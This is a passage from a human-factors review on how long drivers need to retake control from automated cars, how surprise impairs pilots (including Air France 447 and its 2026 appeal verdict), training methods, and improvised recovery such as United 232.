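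Merat and colleagues suggested that 40 seconds might be a comfortable transition time. A driver whose steering is still uneven can often brake for an obstacle or go round it, so 40 seconds is not a minimum safe time budget. It does show that drivers are not back to normal when the usual measure of takeover time ends. They would be poorly prepared for a second problem in the same half-minute, such as a car cutting in just after the roadworks. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites a study in which some drivers had taken over successfully by the usual measure, but could do nothing beyond pressing the brake to prevent a collision.

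The four sets of results fit together once it is clear what each team measured.

| Work | People and situation | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 4,556 people in 129 studies, mostly urgent takeovers | Time to the first steering, braking or button press | Mean of 2.72 seconds |
| Eriksson and Stanton | 26 drivers under no time pressure | Time to resume control after a prompt | 1.9 to 25.7 seconds |
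| Lu and colleagues | 34 people watching traffic clips | Accuracy after different viewing times | Levelled off at 7 to 12 seconds for positions; still improving at 20 seconds for speeds |
| Merat and colleagues | 37 drivers after automation switched off | Time until steering settled | About 35 to 40 seconds |

### What makes a takeover slower?

Holding a phone or tablet has one of the largest effects on takeover time. In studies that compared drivers with and without a handheld device, holding one added an average of 1.33 seconds. Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all 520 averages to account for other differences between the experiments. In that model, holding a device lengthened a typical urgent takeover by about a quarter, from 2.15 to 2.71 seconds. The true effect is probably between the two estimates.

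A visual task that left the hands free delayed drivers less than a handheld one, adding 0.29 seconds to the takeover time in the direct comparisons. Zhang and colleagues concluded that drivers should not use handheld devices if they might have to take over urgently, and that a mounted display could be safer.

Drivers take longer to take back control in dense traffic because they have more to check before they act. In a 2016 experiment by Körber and colleagues, which Liang and colleagues include in their review, younger drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. A phone conversation raised those times only slightly, to 2.76 and 3.66 seconds. Older drivers were about as fast as younger ones, and Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age in their larger collection either. Older drivers react more slowly in simple laboratory tests,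 but they may compensate by driving more cautiously or getting less absorbed in other tasks.

Practice also has a strong effect. Drivers took over about a second faster the second time than the first. Of the 129 studies, 92 tested the same people under more than one condition, so many of the published times come from people who had taken over a few minutes earlier and expected to do so again. Those times may be too short for owners of reliable cars, who seldom get that practice and for whom each urgent request may be more like a first attempt.

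Sleep could lengthen takeovers further, but few studies have tested this. In those studies, drivers who had closed their eyes took 1.19 seconds longer to take over than alert drivers with no other task, but closing one's eyes for an experiment is not the same as sleeping. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* describes a more realistic test, in which participants could sleep in a seat that reclined to 45 degrees. When they had to take over, the car raised the seat and gave them 30 seconds, so the takeover included waking and sitting up.

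In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of hazard type and mental load in one driving-simulator experiment. Each participant encountered a moving pedestrian and a stationary crash scene. They encountered each hazard with no other task, while holding a conversation, and while doing a task that loaded their working memory. The researchers also recorded heart rate, sweating and activity at the front of the brain.

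The hazard affected how people drove more than the extra tasks did. Drivers' manoeuvres took longer and varied more with the pedestrian than at the crash scene. This doesn't contradict the earlier evidence on handheld devices, because Azimi and colleagues studied semi-automated driving, in which the driver is supposed to be monitoring the road, and neither task put a phone in the driver's hand. The result does suggest that a camera or heart-rate sensor that measures only the driver can miss much of what determines how the takeover will go. A longer manoeuvre is not always worse, because a careful driver may have to keep adjusting to a moving pedestrian.

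### Predicting the first seconds of manual control

If a car could tell that a takeover was going badly, it might be able to correct the driver's steering or braking before a crash. Many cars already check that the driver's hands are on the wheel and eyes are on the road. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, point out that passing these checks correlates only weakly with taking over safely. This is to be expected if drivers can hold the wheel and look at the road before they understand the situation.

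It is hard to predict how well a driver will control the car in this period because the driver's state is changing quickly. Sun and colleagues cite an earlier attempt to tell good control from bad within a three-second window, which reached an F1 score of only 64 per cent even with several physiological measures. The F1 score combines the share of bad cases a system catches with the share of its warnings that are right.

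Their own approach is to simulate a driver who tries to drive well but has three limitations:

- She misjudges the distance to other vehicles, with errors that grow with distance up to a maximum.
- She reacts especially strongly to anything that is rapidly getting larger in her view.
- Her steering and pedal movements come a short time after she decides on them.

A computer trains the simulated driver by trial and error, rewarding good driving. When a real driver takes over, the computer compares her first movements with those of simulated drivers with milder or more severe limitations. It gives more weight to the versions that match and uses them to predict what she will do next. If she is responding late, for example, the estimated delay and predicted risk both rise. The computer repeats this continually, because a driver who is slow in the first second may be alert by the third.

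Sun and colleagues tested the model with 41 participants in a vehicle-in-the-loop study, which combines a real vehicle with simulated surroundings. The model identified more of the hazardous takeovers, and did so earlier, than a version whose limitations stayed fixed. Its estimates also changed with measurements of where drivers looked, which is some evidence that it was following real changes in perception and not just fitting the car's path.

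The model learns about a driver from her actions, so it can't help determine how early the car should send the takeover request, because she hasn't touched the controls by then. It is useful in the few seconds after the request, when the car might still be able to prevent a mistake.

### Setting the time budget

A time budget has to cover more than the driver's first movement. Liang and colleagues define it as

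time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is the time left for the driver to complete the manoeuvre and regain stable control before the car reaches its limit. Across ten studies, takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer averaged 6 seconds, for a total time budget of about 8.7 seconds. In a 2021 experiment, researchers tested buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds, and 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions within the chosen limit.

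Liang and colleagues also list 11 studies that recommended time budgets, ranging from 5 to 15 seconds. These recommendations are weaker evidence than they look, because eight of the 11 studies recommended the longest budget they had tested or an even longer one. Several tested nothing above 7 or 8 seconds, so they could show that shorter budgets were too short but not that the longest was enough.

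Some real vehicles give far less warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports track tests in which the automation let two vehicles leave their lanes. One warned the driver about 0.56 seconds before leaving its lane, and the other about 0.47 seconds before. Hardly any driver could go from reading a phone to steering in half a second, so a person using such a system has to be watching the road already.

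An illustrative calculation shows how much the choice of time budget matters. Suppose the median takeover time for a group of drivers is 5 seconds. Typically, most drivers are fairly quick and a few take much longer, so suppose also that the times follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. With a log standard deviation of 0.5, about two-thirds of drivers take between 3.0 and 8.2 seconds, and the mean is 5.7 seconds.

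The share of drivers who miss a budget of B seconds is then

1 − Φ(ln(B ÷ 5) ÷ 0.5)

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve below a given value. For a budget of 10 seconds, ln(2) ÷ 0.5 is 1.39, and about 8 per cent of the curve lies above that.

| Time budget | Drivers who miss it | Distance covered at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7 seconds (the mean) | 40% | 189 metres |
| 7 seconds | 25% | 233 metres |
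| 10 seconds | 8% | 333 metres |
| 11.4 seconds | 5% | 380 metres |
| 15 seconds | 1.4% | 500 metres |
| 20 seconds | 0.3% | 667 metres |

If a designer allowed drivers only the mean takeover time, two in five would not have enough time. Even 10 seconds, twice the median, is too short for one driver in 12. For all but one driver in 20 to have enough time, the car has to detect the problem 380 metres ahead.

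A small increase in the typical time causes a large increase in the share of drivers who take too long. If every driver held a phone and took 26 per cent longer, as in the statistical model fitted by Zhang and colleagues, the median would rise by only 1.3 seconds, to 6.3 seconds. But the share who miss the 10-second budget would rise from 8 to 18 per cent. Reporting only the averages would make the phone look much less dangerous than it is.

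The table also overstates how many drivers respond in time, because it includes those who first steer or brake just before the budget runs out. If the manoeuvre takes another 4 seconds to complete, a driver has to start it within 6 seconds of the request, and about 36 per cent of these drivers would not.

The numbers in this example are assumptions. Zhang and colleagues did find that a log-normal curve fitted their data better than an ordinary bell curve, but the data were averages from experiments, not individual drivers' times. They warned that their results can't show how long a safe time budget is. The far end of the curve is especially doubtful. On that curve, one driver in 100,000 would need more than 42 seconds, but a driver who has fallen ill may not respond at all.

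A longer budget also has drawbacks. Drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it, and the car's sensors have a limited range. Liang and colleagues therefore favour budgets that adapt to the driver and the situation. A car might predict from the traffic and the phone in the driver's hand that she will be slow to respond, and send its request earlier. This would work for roadworks that the car knows about a kilometre in advance, but not for a load falling from the lorry in front, because the car could not have sent the request any earlier.

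When designers decide how much time to give drivers to take back control, they should consider how many will still be too slow, and what will happen to them, before looking at the average response time. Wherever the car can't give the slowest drivers enough time, it has to be able to slow down and stop safely without their help.

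## What does surprise do to trained operators, and how far does training help?

Surprised pilots respond later and miss steps in procedures they carried out correctly a few minutes earlier. Training can reduce these effects, especially if the problems in training vary and come without warning. The benefit seems to extend to new problems that resemble the practised ones, but the one test with an unrelated problem showed no clear benefit. Almost all this evidence comes from airline pilots, who practise emergencies in simulators every year. Drivers, who get no such practice, may well do worse.

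### Startle and surprise

Startle is a brief reflex to something sudden and intense, such as a bang. According to *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, a 2026 study, the reflex typically comes within a tenth of a second. The person blinks, grimaces, raises the shoulders and bends the elbows. If the threat persists, a longer stress response follows, in which the heart beats faster and concentrating on a plan becomes harder.

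Surprise is a slower, mental response to a mismatch between what a person believes and what they observe. It makes them stop and look for an explanation.

Startle and surprise can each happen without the other. Lightning may startle pilots in a thunderstorm even when they fully expect it. A fuel reading slightly too low for the distance flown may surprise them without startling them. *Airline Pilots’ Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise* describes surprises as common in aviation but often inconsequential. The harder ones tend to involve conflicting cues, or automation that doesn't do what the pilots expect.

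If startle and stress are the main problem, training should teach pilots to calm down or get used to alarms. If surprise is the main problem, it should give them practice in working out what is happening.

Startle alone can impair performance. Experiments by Richard Thackray in the 1960s and 1970s showed that a startling noise disrupted performance on a tracking task for at least 30 seconds. In a 2016 simulator study by Wayne Martin and colleagues, pilots flew two approaches in which they had to break off the landing and climb away. During one of them, they also heard a fire alarm and an explosion. The noise gave them no reason to change their plan, but a third of the pilots started the climb late. Half a minute is a long time close to the ground. In cruise, though, a crew usually has several minutes to deal with a problem, and the startle itself should wear off well before that time runs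 out.

### Dropping one explanation and finding another

*The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) explains the effects of surprise with a model based on "frames". A frame is a mental structure that links separate observations into one explanation and suggests what to expect and what to do. For example, a pilot can use the simple frame "the autopilot is climbing to the altitude I selected" to explain the raised nose, the engine noise and the changing altimeter together.

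In the model, a pilot deals with a surprise in four steps:

1. She notices something and interprets it with the frame she is using.
2. If it doesn't fit, and the mismatch is large enough for her to notice, she is surprised.
3. She looks for the cause. She may decide that she misread the instrument, add a detail to her frame, or give the frame up and adopt another.
4. She acts on the frame she now has, and the aircraft's response gives her something new to interpret.

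Replacing one frame with another is called reframing. It takes slow, deliberate thought, because the pilot has to hold several facts in mind and see how they could fit together. Stress makes this harder by drawing her attention to whatever seems most threatening and by reducing how much she can hold in mind. If she gives up the old frame without finding a new one, she can no longer make sense of the instrument readings as a whole, and she may respond to them one at a time without a plan.

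She may also choose the wrong new frame. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* notes that stress can make people adopt an explanation that a recent experience has brought to mind, even if it only partly fits. An incident near Brisbane in 2013 probably shows this. The crew of a Boeing 737 unintentionally selected the wrong autopilot mode, and the aircraft began to climb when they expected it to descend. They noticed quickly and disconnected the autopilot. Later the aircraft began to bank to the left because the rudder was slightly off centre and the autopilot was no longer correcting for it. The crew blamed the autopilot again and took 80 seconds to realise that it wasn't on.

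A model like this is easy to fit to an accident afterwards, because investigators can nearly always find an explanation that the crew believed for too long. A better test is to give pilots a task they know how to do and vary only whether they expect it.

### Practised emergencies at unexpected moments

Airline pilots usually know what a training session will include. They may even know the order of the exercises, because regulators require standard tests and colleagues discuss the sessions. In 2013 Steve Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested whether such training prepares pilots for unannounced emergencies. Casner was a research psychologist at NASA's Ames Research Center, and the other two were airline pilots, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015).

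In one study, 18 airline pilots faced three abnormal events that pilots have to practise regularly. These included a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and wind shear, a sudden change in the wind. Each pilot faced the events both in the form familiar from training and unannounced.

When the events came in their familiar form, the pilots responded appropriately and in similar ways. When the same events came unannounced, the pilots responded more slowly and less appropriately, and they differed widely from one another. Casner and his colleagues concluded that the pilots had learned responses specific to the training session. A pilot who knows that the next exercise is a stall practises recovering from it but not recognising it.

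Jeffery Schroeder and colleagues found something similar in 2014. They led pilots to expect a different event, then used a sudden tailwind to stall the simulated aircraft on final approach. All the pilots were highly surprised, and 78 per cent made errors in a recovery procedure they had carried out many times. But the pilots were not also tested on an expected stall, so some of the errors might have happened without the surprise.

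Landman and colleagues made that comparison with 20 airline pilots, who averaged almost 7,000 flying hours. They taught the pilots the standard stall recovery. In a moving simulator, the pilots then practised recovering from eight dangerous situations, four of them stalls. Each pilot then flew into the same stall twice, once expecting it and once not. Half had the expected stall first.

For the expected stall, the experimenters told the pilots that something would stall the aircraft when they passed a landmark after three minutes. For the unexpected stall, they said that a new part of the experiment, on illusions of movement, had begun. Just before the landmark, they asked each pilot to look away from the flight displays and rate how sick he felt on a scale in the lower right of the cockpit. A tailwind then cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds, as in the expected stall.

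| Step in the recovery | Pilots who did it when expecting the stall | Pilots who did it when surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Disengage the autothrottle first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Begin by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Push down far enough, and don't pull up too early | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use the pitch trim to help keep the nose down | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

On average, pilots met 2.3 of the four criteria when they expected the stall and only one when they did not. No pilot did better when surprised. The largest drop was in lowering the nose, which is the most important step because it ends the stall.

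The surprised pilots also took longer to respond, 4.1 seconds against 2.0. The delay can't be attributed to surprise alone, because these pilots were distracted and had to look back at the displays first. Distraction is a less convincing explanation for the missed steps, because pilots missed most of them after they had started to respond.

Fear doesn't seem to explain the result. The pilots' heart rates rose by about 14 beats a minute in both stalls, and they did not report significantly more anxiety when surprised. One pilot said he had a different "mental image" of the task and had to switch, which is close to what the model describes. But their startle ratings rose from 1.2 to 4.3 out of 10, so the experiment does not completely separate startle from surprise. A simulator also can't reproduce the fear of a real emergency, which could make reframing even harder.

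All 20 pilots recovered from both stalls without approaching the aircraft's safety limits. On average, they lost about 185 feet more altitude in the surprise stall than in the expected one, a difference that matters little at 35,000 feet but a great deal just before landing. Many had also missed steps in the expected stall, so the short practice session had not made them proficient. With more thorough training, they might have done better when surprised.

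### Which flying skills fade?

A pilot who has found the right explanation still needs the skills to act on it. Bainbridge thought operators would lose both manual skill and knowledge if automation did their work. For pilots, the loss of knowledge seems more serious.

In a classic 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly by instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. They could still scan the instruments and handle the controls fairly well. They were much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of which steps remained and recognising abnormal situations.

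Airline pilots fly often, but with automation. Researchers tested how this affects the skills of sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. The pilots flew a simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center with different parts of the automation switched off. A copilot carried out routine tasks but gave no advice. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally or something else.

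The 16 pilots had kept their hand-flying skills quite well, though only two ever practised with the autopilot, the autothrottle and the flight director (a display that shows which control movements to make) all off. When they flew an approach this way, only one strayed off the runway's centreline by the full width of the instrument's scale, and two strayed that far from the correct descent path. Speed control suffered more when they had to abandon the approach. In one of the two hand-flown conditions, they missed 12 of 32 target speeds by more than 10 knots.

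The pilots had more trouble when they had to navigate without the flight management computer, which normally follows the route for them. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune the old radio beacons, but the pilots lost track of where they were and what came next. Seven missed the point at which they should have abandoned the approach, six then failed to fly the published heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error.

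The most revealing test was of instrument failures. The experimenters had secretly disabled the warnings that normally identify a faulty instrument.

| Failure | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot's altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their altitude |
| The pilot's heading indicator was wrong | 15 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 6 strayed from their heading |
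| All the airspeed indicators were wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 15 came close to a stall |

Nearly all the pilots saw that something was wrong, but many kept following the faulty instrument. In the airspeed failure, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one set it off 13 times. The pilots evidently found it much easier to notice a mismatch than to act on the right explanation.

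Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings in the airspeed failure (0.76). Pilots who think about something else while the computer navigates may be losing skills they would keep by following along. But a correlation among 16 people can't establish that, and pilots who find navigation easy may instead be better at concentrating.

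The test also measured the pilots only once, so it shows which skills were weak but not how far each had declined. Manual skills do not always last. In 2016 Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann compared how precisely 126 airline pilots flew an approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, were less precise. The 747 pilots had all learned to fly by hand before they came to rely on automation, and a pilot who never learns to do so thoroughly has less skill to retain.

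### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. This accident did more than any other to make surprise part of pilots' training. The crew faced a failure like the last one in the 747 simulator, except that their airspeed indicators disagreed with one another and were wrong for only about a minute.

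The aircraft measured its airspeed with pitot tubes, which face forward and sense the pressure of the oncoming air. Ice crystals blocked them as the aircraft flew at 35,000 feet near a line of storms. The timeline below comes from two reports by BEA, the French authority that investigates civil aviation accidents: *Initial accident investigation report on the Airbus A330-203 flight AF 447* and *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

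| Time (UTC) | Aircraft | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| About 02:02 | Cruising on autopilot | The captain leaves for his rest break, with two copilots at the controls |
| 02:10:05 | Autopilot disconnects, then the automatic thrust; the aircraft rolls to the right | The copilot flying takes control, moves the stick left and pulls it back; a stall warning sounds briefly, twice |
| 02:10:16 | Climbing, at up to 7,000 feet per minute | The other copilot says that they have lost the speeds |
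| 02:10:51 | Stall warning starts again, near 37,500 feet | The copilot flying selects full thrust and keeps pulling back |
| About 02:11:42 | Falling through 35,000 feet at about 10,000 feet per minute; the stall warning stops | The captain returns |
| 02:12:02 | Still falling, nose up | Both copilots say that they have no valid indications |
| About 02:12:17 | Airspeed readings become valid again and the stall warning restarts | The copilot flying pushes the nose down for a time |
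| About 02:13:47 | Below 10,000 feet | Both copilots move their sticks at once; one hands control to the other |
| 02:14:28 | Recording ends | |

The aircraft crashed 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. At first it was flying normally, and the crew only had to keep it that way. The procedure for unreliable airspeed is to hold a known nose angle and engine thrust, which together produce a safe speed even if no instrument can show it. BEA found that the crew never connected the loss of airspeed readings with this procedure.

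The automation made reframing harder. When the A330 lost reliable airspeed readings, its flight controls switched to a mode called alternate law, which lacks the normal mode's protection against stalling. One copilot mentioned the change, but nothing in how the crew then flew the aircraft suggests that they understood what it meant.

The stall warning was also misleading. It depended on the angle at which air met the wings, which the computers treated as invalid whenever the measured airspeed was below 60 knots. The warning sounded for 54 seconds, then stopped because the aircraft had stalled so deeply that the readings had become invalid. When the copilot correctly pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning came back. A pilot who had not recognised the stall could easily have concluded that pushing down was the mistake.

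None of the three pilots clearly identified the stall. They may have thought the aircraft was flying too fast. Pilots had learned a great deal about the dangers of excessive speed at high altitude and had little training in stalls there, so overspeed would have come to mind more easily. The shaking that comes with a stall can also occur when an aircraft flies too fast. The captain was away when the trouble began. When he came back, the instruments appeared to contradict one another and the copilots gave him no diagnosis.

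BEA concluded that the startle effect played a major role in both the first control inputs and the crew's failure to understand the situation. Startle is a plausible cause of the abrupt inputs in the first few seconds, but it does not explain the next four minutes well. The crew's trouble during that time looks more like failed reframing under severe stress. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes BEA calling the inputs "inappropriate". Other crews of similar Airbus aircraft had lost their airspeed data in the same way and kept control.

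BEA also criticised the training. The copilots had never practised the unreliable-airspeed procedure or manual flying at high altitude. Airline exercises were repetitive and well known to crews, so they did not test whether pilots could react to the unexpected. BEA recommended that regulators bring surprise into training and make simulators behave more realistically outside normal flight.

### What the courts decided

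BEA investigates only to improve safety, so it left criminal responsibility to the courts. The case took 17 years to reach an appeal verdict. Air France was accused of failing to train its pilots for iced-up pitot tubes despite knowing the risk. AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026) reports that Airbus was accused of not doing enough to inform airlines and crews urgently about the faults, or to ensure that pilots trained for them.

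In 2023 a Paris court acquitted Air France and Airbus. It found that they had made mistakes but that no one had proved these caused the crash. On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies of manslaughter and fined each the maximum, €225,000. According to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*, the court held them "solely and entirely responsible". The presiding judge said that the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes within which the pilots acted, and that the companies could have prevented the crash if they had fully grasped how serious the failure was.

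The prosecutors' allegations included poor training and a failure to follow up earlier incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over Atlantic crash* (2026). Both companies said they would appeal, so the conviction may not be final.

The appeal court's view of causation fits the experiments better than the companies' argument that pilot error was to blame. If most trained pilots skip steps of a known procedure when a stall surprises them, an airline or manufacturer can foresee that some crews will mishandle an unfamiliar failure. The verdict doesn't establish what training would have saved this crew, and experiments are needed to find out.

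### Making a known event familiar

After the accident, regulators required more training in preventing and recovering from a loss of control. European rules added surprise and startle to this training from 2016, and the US Federal Aviation Administration told instructors to "be inventive" in creating them in the simulator.

Practising a stall at high altitude, or a loss of airspeed readings, gives pilots a frame for interpreting these events that the crew of Air France 447 seem to have lacked. Both can happen again, so the practice is worthwhile. But if the instructor announces the event, pilots may learn only how to respond to it, not how to recognise it. The 747 pilots who said their airlines at least sometimes gave them practice with puzzling instrument readings did no better in any of the three failures than those who got none. The practice may have covered only a few familiar faults.

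Simply exposing pilots to loud noises and sudden jolts looks less promising. People startle less when a noise is repeated, but the reflex recovers after a period without the noise, so an annual session is unlikely to have a lasting effect. Such exposure also gives pilots no practice in making sense of what they see.

### Varied and unannounced problems

A more ambitious aim is to prepare pilots for problems they have not practised. In a simulator at Delft University of Technology, 20 airline pilots practised handling engine and rudder failures in a small twin-propeller aircraft that was unfamiliar to nearly all of them. When one engine produces more thrust than the other, the aircraft tends to turn and roll. The pilot can hold it straight with the rudder and the ailerons, the surfaces that control roll, but both become less effective as the aircraft slows.

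Each pilot flew 14 practice runs. Ten knew before each set of runs what would fail and how to respond, and they repeated similar failures one after another. The other ten knew only that something would fail. Their failures came in mixed order, on different sides and at different moments, with changes in the wind and visibility. They learned what had happened and how to deal with it only after the first run of each pair.

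Both groups then took off on what seemed to be an ordinary circuit. The right engine lost more than half its power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Nobody had taught the pilots how to land in that condition. At the usual landing speed they would not have enough control to counter the uneven thrust, so they had to work out that they should land faster or use very little power.

Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway. In the other group of ten, only two did, while four lost control in the air and four came down elsewhere. When they had slowed to 80 knots, the speed at which control became critical, the pilots with varied practice had the good engine at 19 per cent power on average, compared with 56 per cent in the other group. Some pilots in the other group added power when they lost control, which made it worse.

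Before this flight, the experimenters had tested both groups on a problem unrelated to thrust, an airspeed indicator that gradually began to read too low. The pilots with varied practice identified it after 118 seconds on average and the others after 136. With nine pilots to compare in each group, a difference that size could easily be due to chance.

Together, the two results suggest that varied practice taught pilots enough about how uneven thrust works to apply that knowledge in a new situation, but didn't make them much better at handling surprises in general. So few pilots took part that the experiment could have missed a modest general benefit. The pilots also took the test within minutes of their practice, so the results can't show whether the advantage would last until the next year's training.

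Airlines can make training less predictable without much new equipment. An instructor can leave the failure out of the briefing, change its timing and mix it with others. The obstacles are mostly organisational. Airline pilots spend roughly 16 hours a year in the simulator, and about half their training time goes on tests, which have to be the same for everyone. Even in the other half, airlines collect performance data and want comparable exercises, and pilots then tell one another what to expect.

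The choice of practice problems matters more than their number. A training department can't rehearse every possible failure, but it can vary problems that depend on the same principle, such as how nose angle and thrust together determine speed. A crew that understood this principle well could apply it to blocked pitot tubes, a computer fault or a failure nobody has thought of. That understanding would help less with a system the pilots didn't know existed, as on the Boeing 737 MAX that crashed in 2018.

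### Routines for regaining composure

A short routine for moments of confusion could in principle help with any event. In one four-step version, the pilot deliberately relaxes, calls out the basic flight readings, identifies the problem and makes a plan. The steps are meant to interrupt a hasty response and make the pilot look at the whole situation before settling on an explanation.

In a simulator experiment, 12 pilots learned this routine and 12 others had the same training without it. Both groups then flew four startling and surprising scenarios. The pilots who learned the routine planned further ahead and made more decisions before events forced them to. But their first responses seemed worse, and they tended to start the routine too early.

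That is a drawback in a stall or wind shear, where the first few seconds count. The routine makes sense only once the aircraft is under control, so pilots have to practise deciding when to use it as well as carrying out the steps. On Air France 447, it would have been most useful after the copilot had levelled the aircraft and set a safe thrust. He never reached that point, so a routine alone might not have saved the flight.

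An airline taught its pilots a simpler method, which was to turn their heads slowly from the side window, across the instruments, to the other pilot. This was meant to stop them from reacting immediately and to put the two pilots in contact with each other. Very few used it in the surprise scenario that followed, and most had a low opinion of it. The airline had spent less time explaining and practising its method than the researchers had spent on the four steps, so the comparison is not entirely fair. Still, the result shows that a method can fail because pilots see no point in it, whether or not it would work if they used it.

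The four-step routine seems more likely than varied practice to help with unrelated events, because it doesn't depend on knowing a particular system. But the evidence for this is limited to four scenarios in one simulator, flown soon after the training. An airline that adopts such a routine should compare crews' responses to unannounced problems months later, not just ask whether they liked the course.

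### Regular manual flying

Regular manual flying addresses a different weakness by maintaining the skills a pilot needs after almost any failure that disconnects the automation. It may also help with surprise indirectly, since a pilot who can hold the aircraft steady without much thought has more attention left to diagnose the problem. Nobody seems to have tested this by giving some pilots months of extra manual flying and then surprising them.

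The skills pilots practise depend on which automation they switch off. If they turn off the autopilot but follow the flight director, they move the controls while a computer still calculates the movements. If they also let the flight management computer follow the route, they practise none of the navigation that gave the 747 pilots so much trouble. To keep those skills, they have to turn off the flight director at times, work out the aircraft's position and the next step themselves, and cross-check their instruments.

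Pilots can do some of this on the ground. Navigation and fault-finding depend less on the feel of the controls, so a desktop simulator may be enough. Pilots can also practise with the automation on, by estimating when to begin the descent before checking the computer's answer. This costs the airline nothing, but it relies on pilots continuing to make the estimate after many flights.

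## What do people do well when nobody foresaw the event?

People can sometimes save an aircraft when they have no procedure for what has happened. They find something familiar in the problem, put working equipment to a new use and drop goals they can no longer safely pursue. But they can do this only if they have some time, a means of control that still works and information they can trust. In one of the best-known rescues in aviation, 112 people died because the pilots had so little control.

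### Five strengths

People contribute at least five abilities in an unforeseen event, and a design can support one while blocking another, so "flexibility" is too vague a name for them.

People can see how a new situation resembles one they know. A train driver who has never encountered a landslip may brake when she sees muddy water pouring down a cutting, because she knows what heavy rain does to loose ground. People also improvise with what is at hand. A lorry driver whose brakes have failed can slow down by using a low gear, a gravel bank or the friction of a crash barrier. He may have to give up one goal to save another, for example by wrecking the lorry to avoid hitting a queue of cars.

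Drivers also read other people's intentions. They slow down for a child watching a ball roll towards the road, before the child has moved. A robotaxi, by contrast, tried to pass a police traffic break, in which a patrol car weaves across the lanes to hold traffic back. *Expert Panel Explores Implications of Human-Machine Interactions* (2012), from the US transport department's Volpe research centre, quotes Daniel Serfaty, head of an engineering firm, who argued that automation was far from an equal team member because it could neither adjust to visual communication nor react to emotional cues. Software interprets images much better now than in 2012, so people may be losing this advantage faster than the others.

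People can divide up a job that nobody has done before. For example, one pilot can fly while the other looks for the cause of the problem, and either can notice when the other has too much to do.

### Recognition-primed decisions

In the 1980s the American psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about difficult decisions. They expected the commanders to have compared at least two options. Most of the time, the commanders had considered only one. Klein called this recognition-primed decision making, and it works roughly as follows:

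1. The commander sees that the fire resembles a kind he knows.
2. The resemblance tells him which signs to watch, what should happen next, which goals are realistic and what people usually do.
3. He imagines taking that action in this particular building. If he foresees a problem, he changes the plan or thinks of another.
4. He acts on the first plan that seems good enough. If events then contradict what he expected, he reconsiders what kind of fire it is.

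The method is fast because he never has to rank a list of options. It can still help when no past case matches the whole problem, because parts of the problem may be familiar. A pilot who has never lost both engines has probably judged hundreds of times whether an aircraft will reach a runway.

Recognition can also fail when an expert matches a situation to the wrong past case, as the crew of Air France 447 may have done. In 2009, Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his research on errors of intuition, agreed that expert intuition deserves trust only where the environment offers reliable cues and the expert has had the chance to learn them through feedback. Much of the original evidence also came from commanders' memories, and people may remember a decision as tidier than it was.

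### Stretching beyond the plan

David Woods, a researcher at Ohio State University, asks what a whole system needs when events exceed its plans. Every system can handle only a certain range of events. A brittle system collapses abruptly at the edge of that range, while one with what Woods calls "graceful extensibility" can handle events beyond it by bringing in people, time or equipment not already committed.

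A system has to start adding capacity before its ordinary capacity runs out, because reserves take time to organise. The autopilot of the Boeing 747 that fell towards the Pacific alerted the crew too late, when it had already reached its limit.

Spare people and time look like waste on an ordinary day, but an organisation that cuts all of them may lose its ability to adapt when something unforeseen happens. Woods's theory is too general for a manager to use it to decide how much reserve is enough. It does suggest examining successful rescues for the reserves the crew still had when the plan no longer applied.

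### United 232: steering with the engines

On 19 July 1989 a United Airlines DC-10 was cruising at 37,000 feet when a disk in its tail engine burst. According to the NTSB's *United Airlines Flight 232* (1990), the damage disabled all three hydraulic systems, and about a minute later the crew had no powered flight controls. The manufacturer, the airline and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had thought losing all three systems so unlikely that they saw no need for a procedure to handle it.

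The aircraft began a descending turn to the right. The captain reduced thrust on the left engine, and the wings started to level. Uneven thrust swings the nose to one side, and on an aircraft with swept wings this also causes a roll, which turns the aircraft. More thrust on both sides made the aircraft climb, and less made it descend.

This was very hard to do well. The aircraft rose and sank in a cycle that lasted about a minute, gaining speed as it descended and losing it as it climbed. Small, well-timed changes in thrust could damp the cycle, but the pilots also needed the two thrust levers to keep the wings level.

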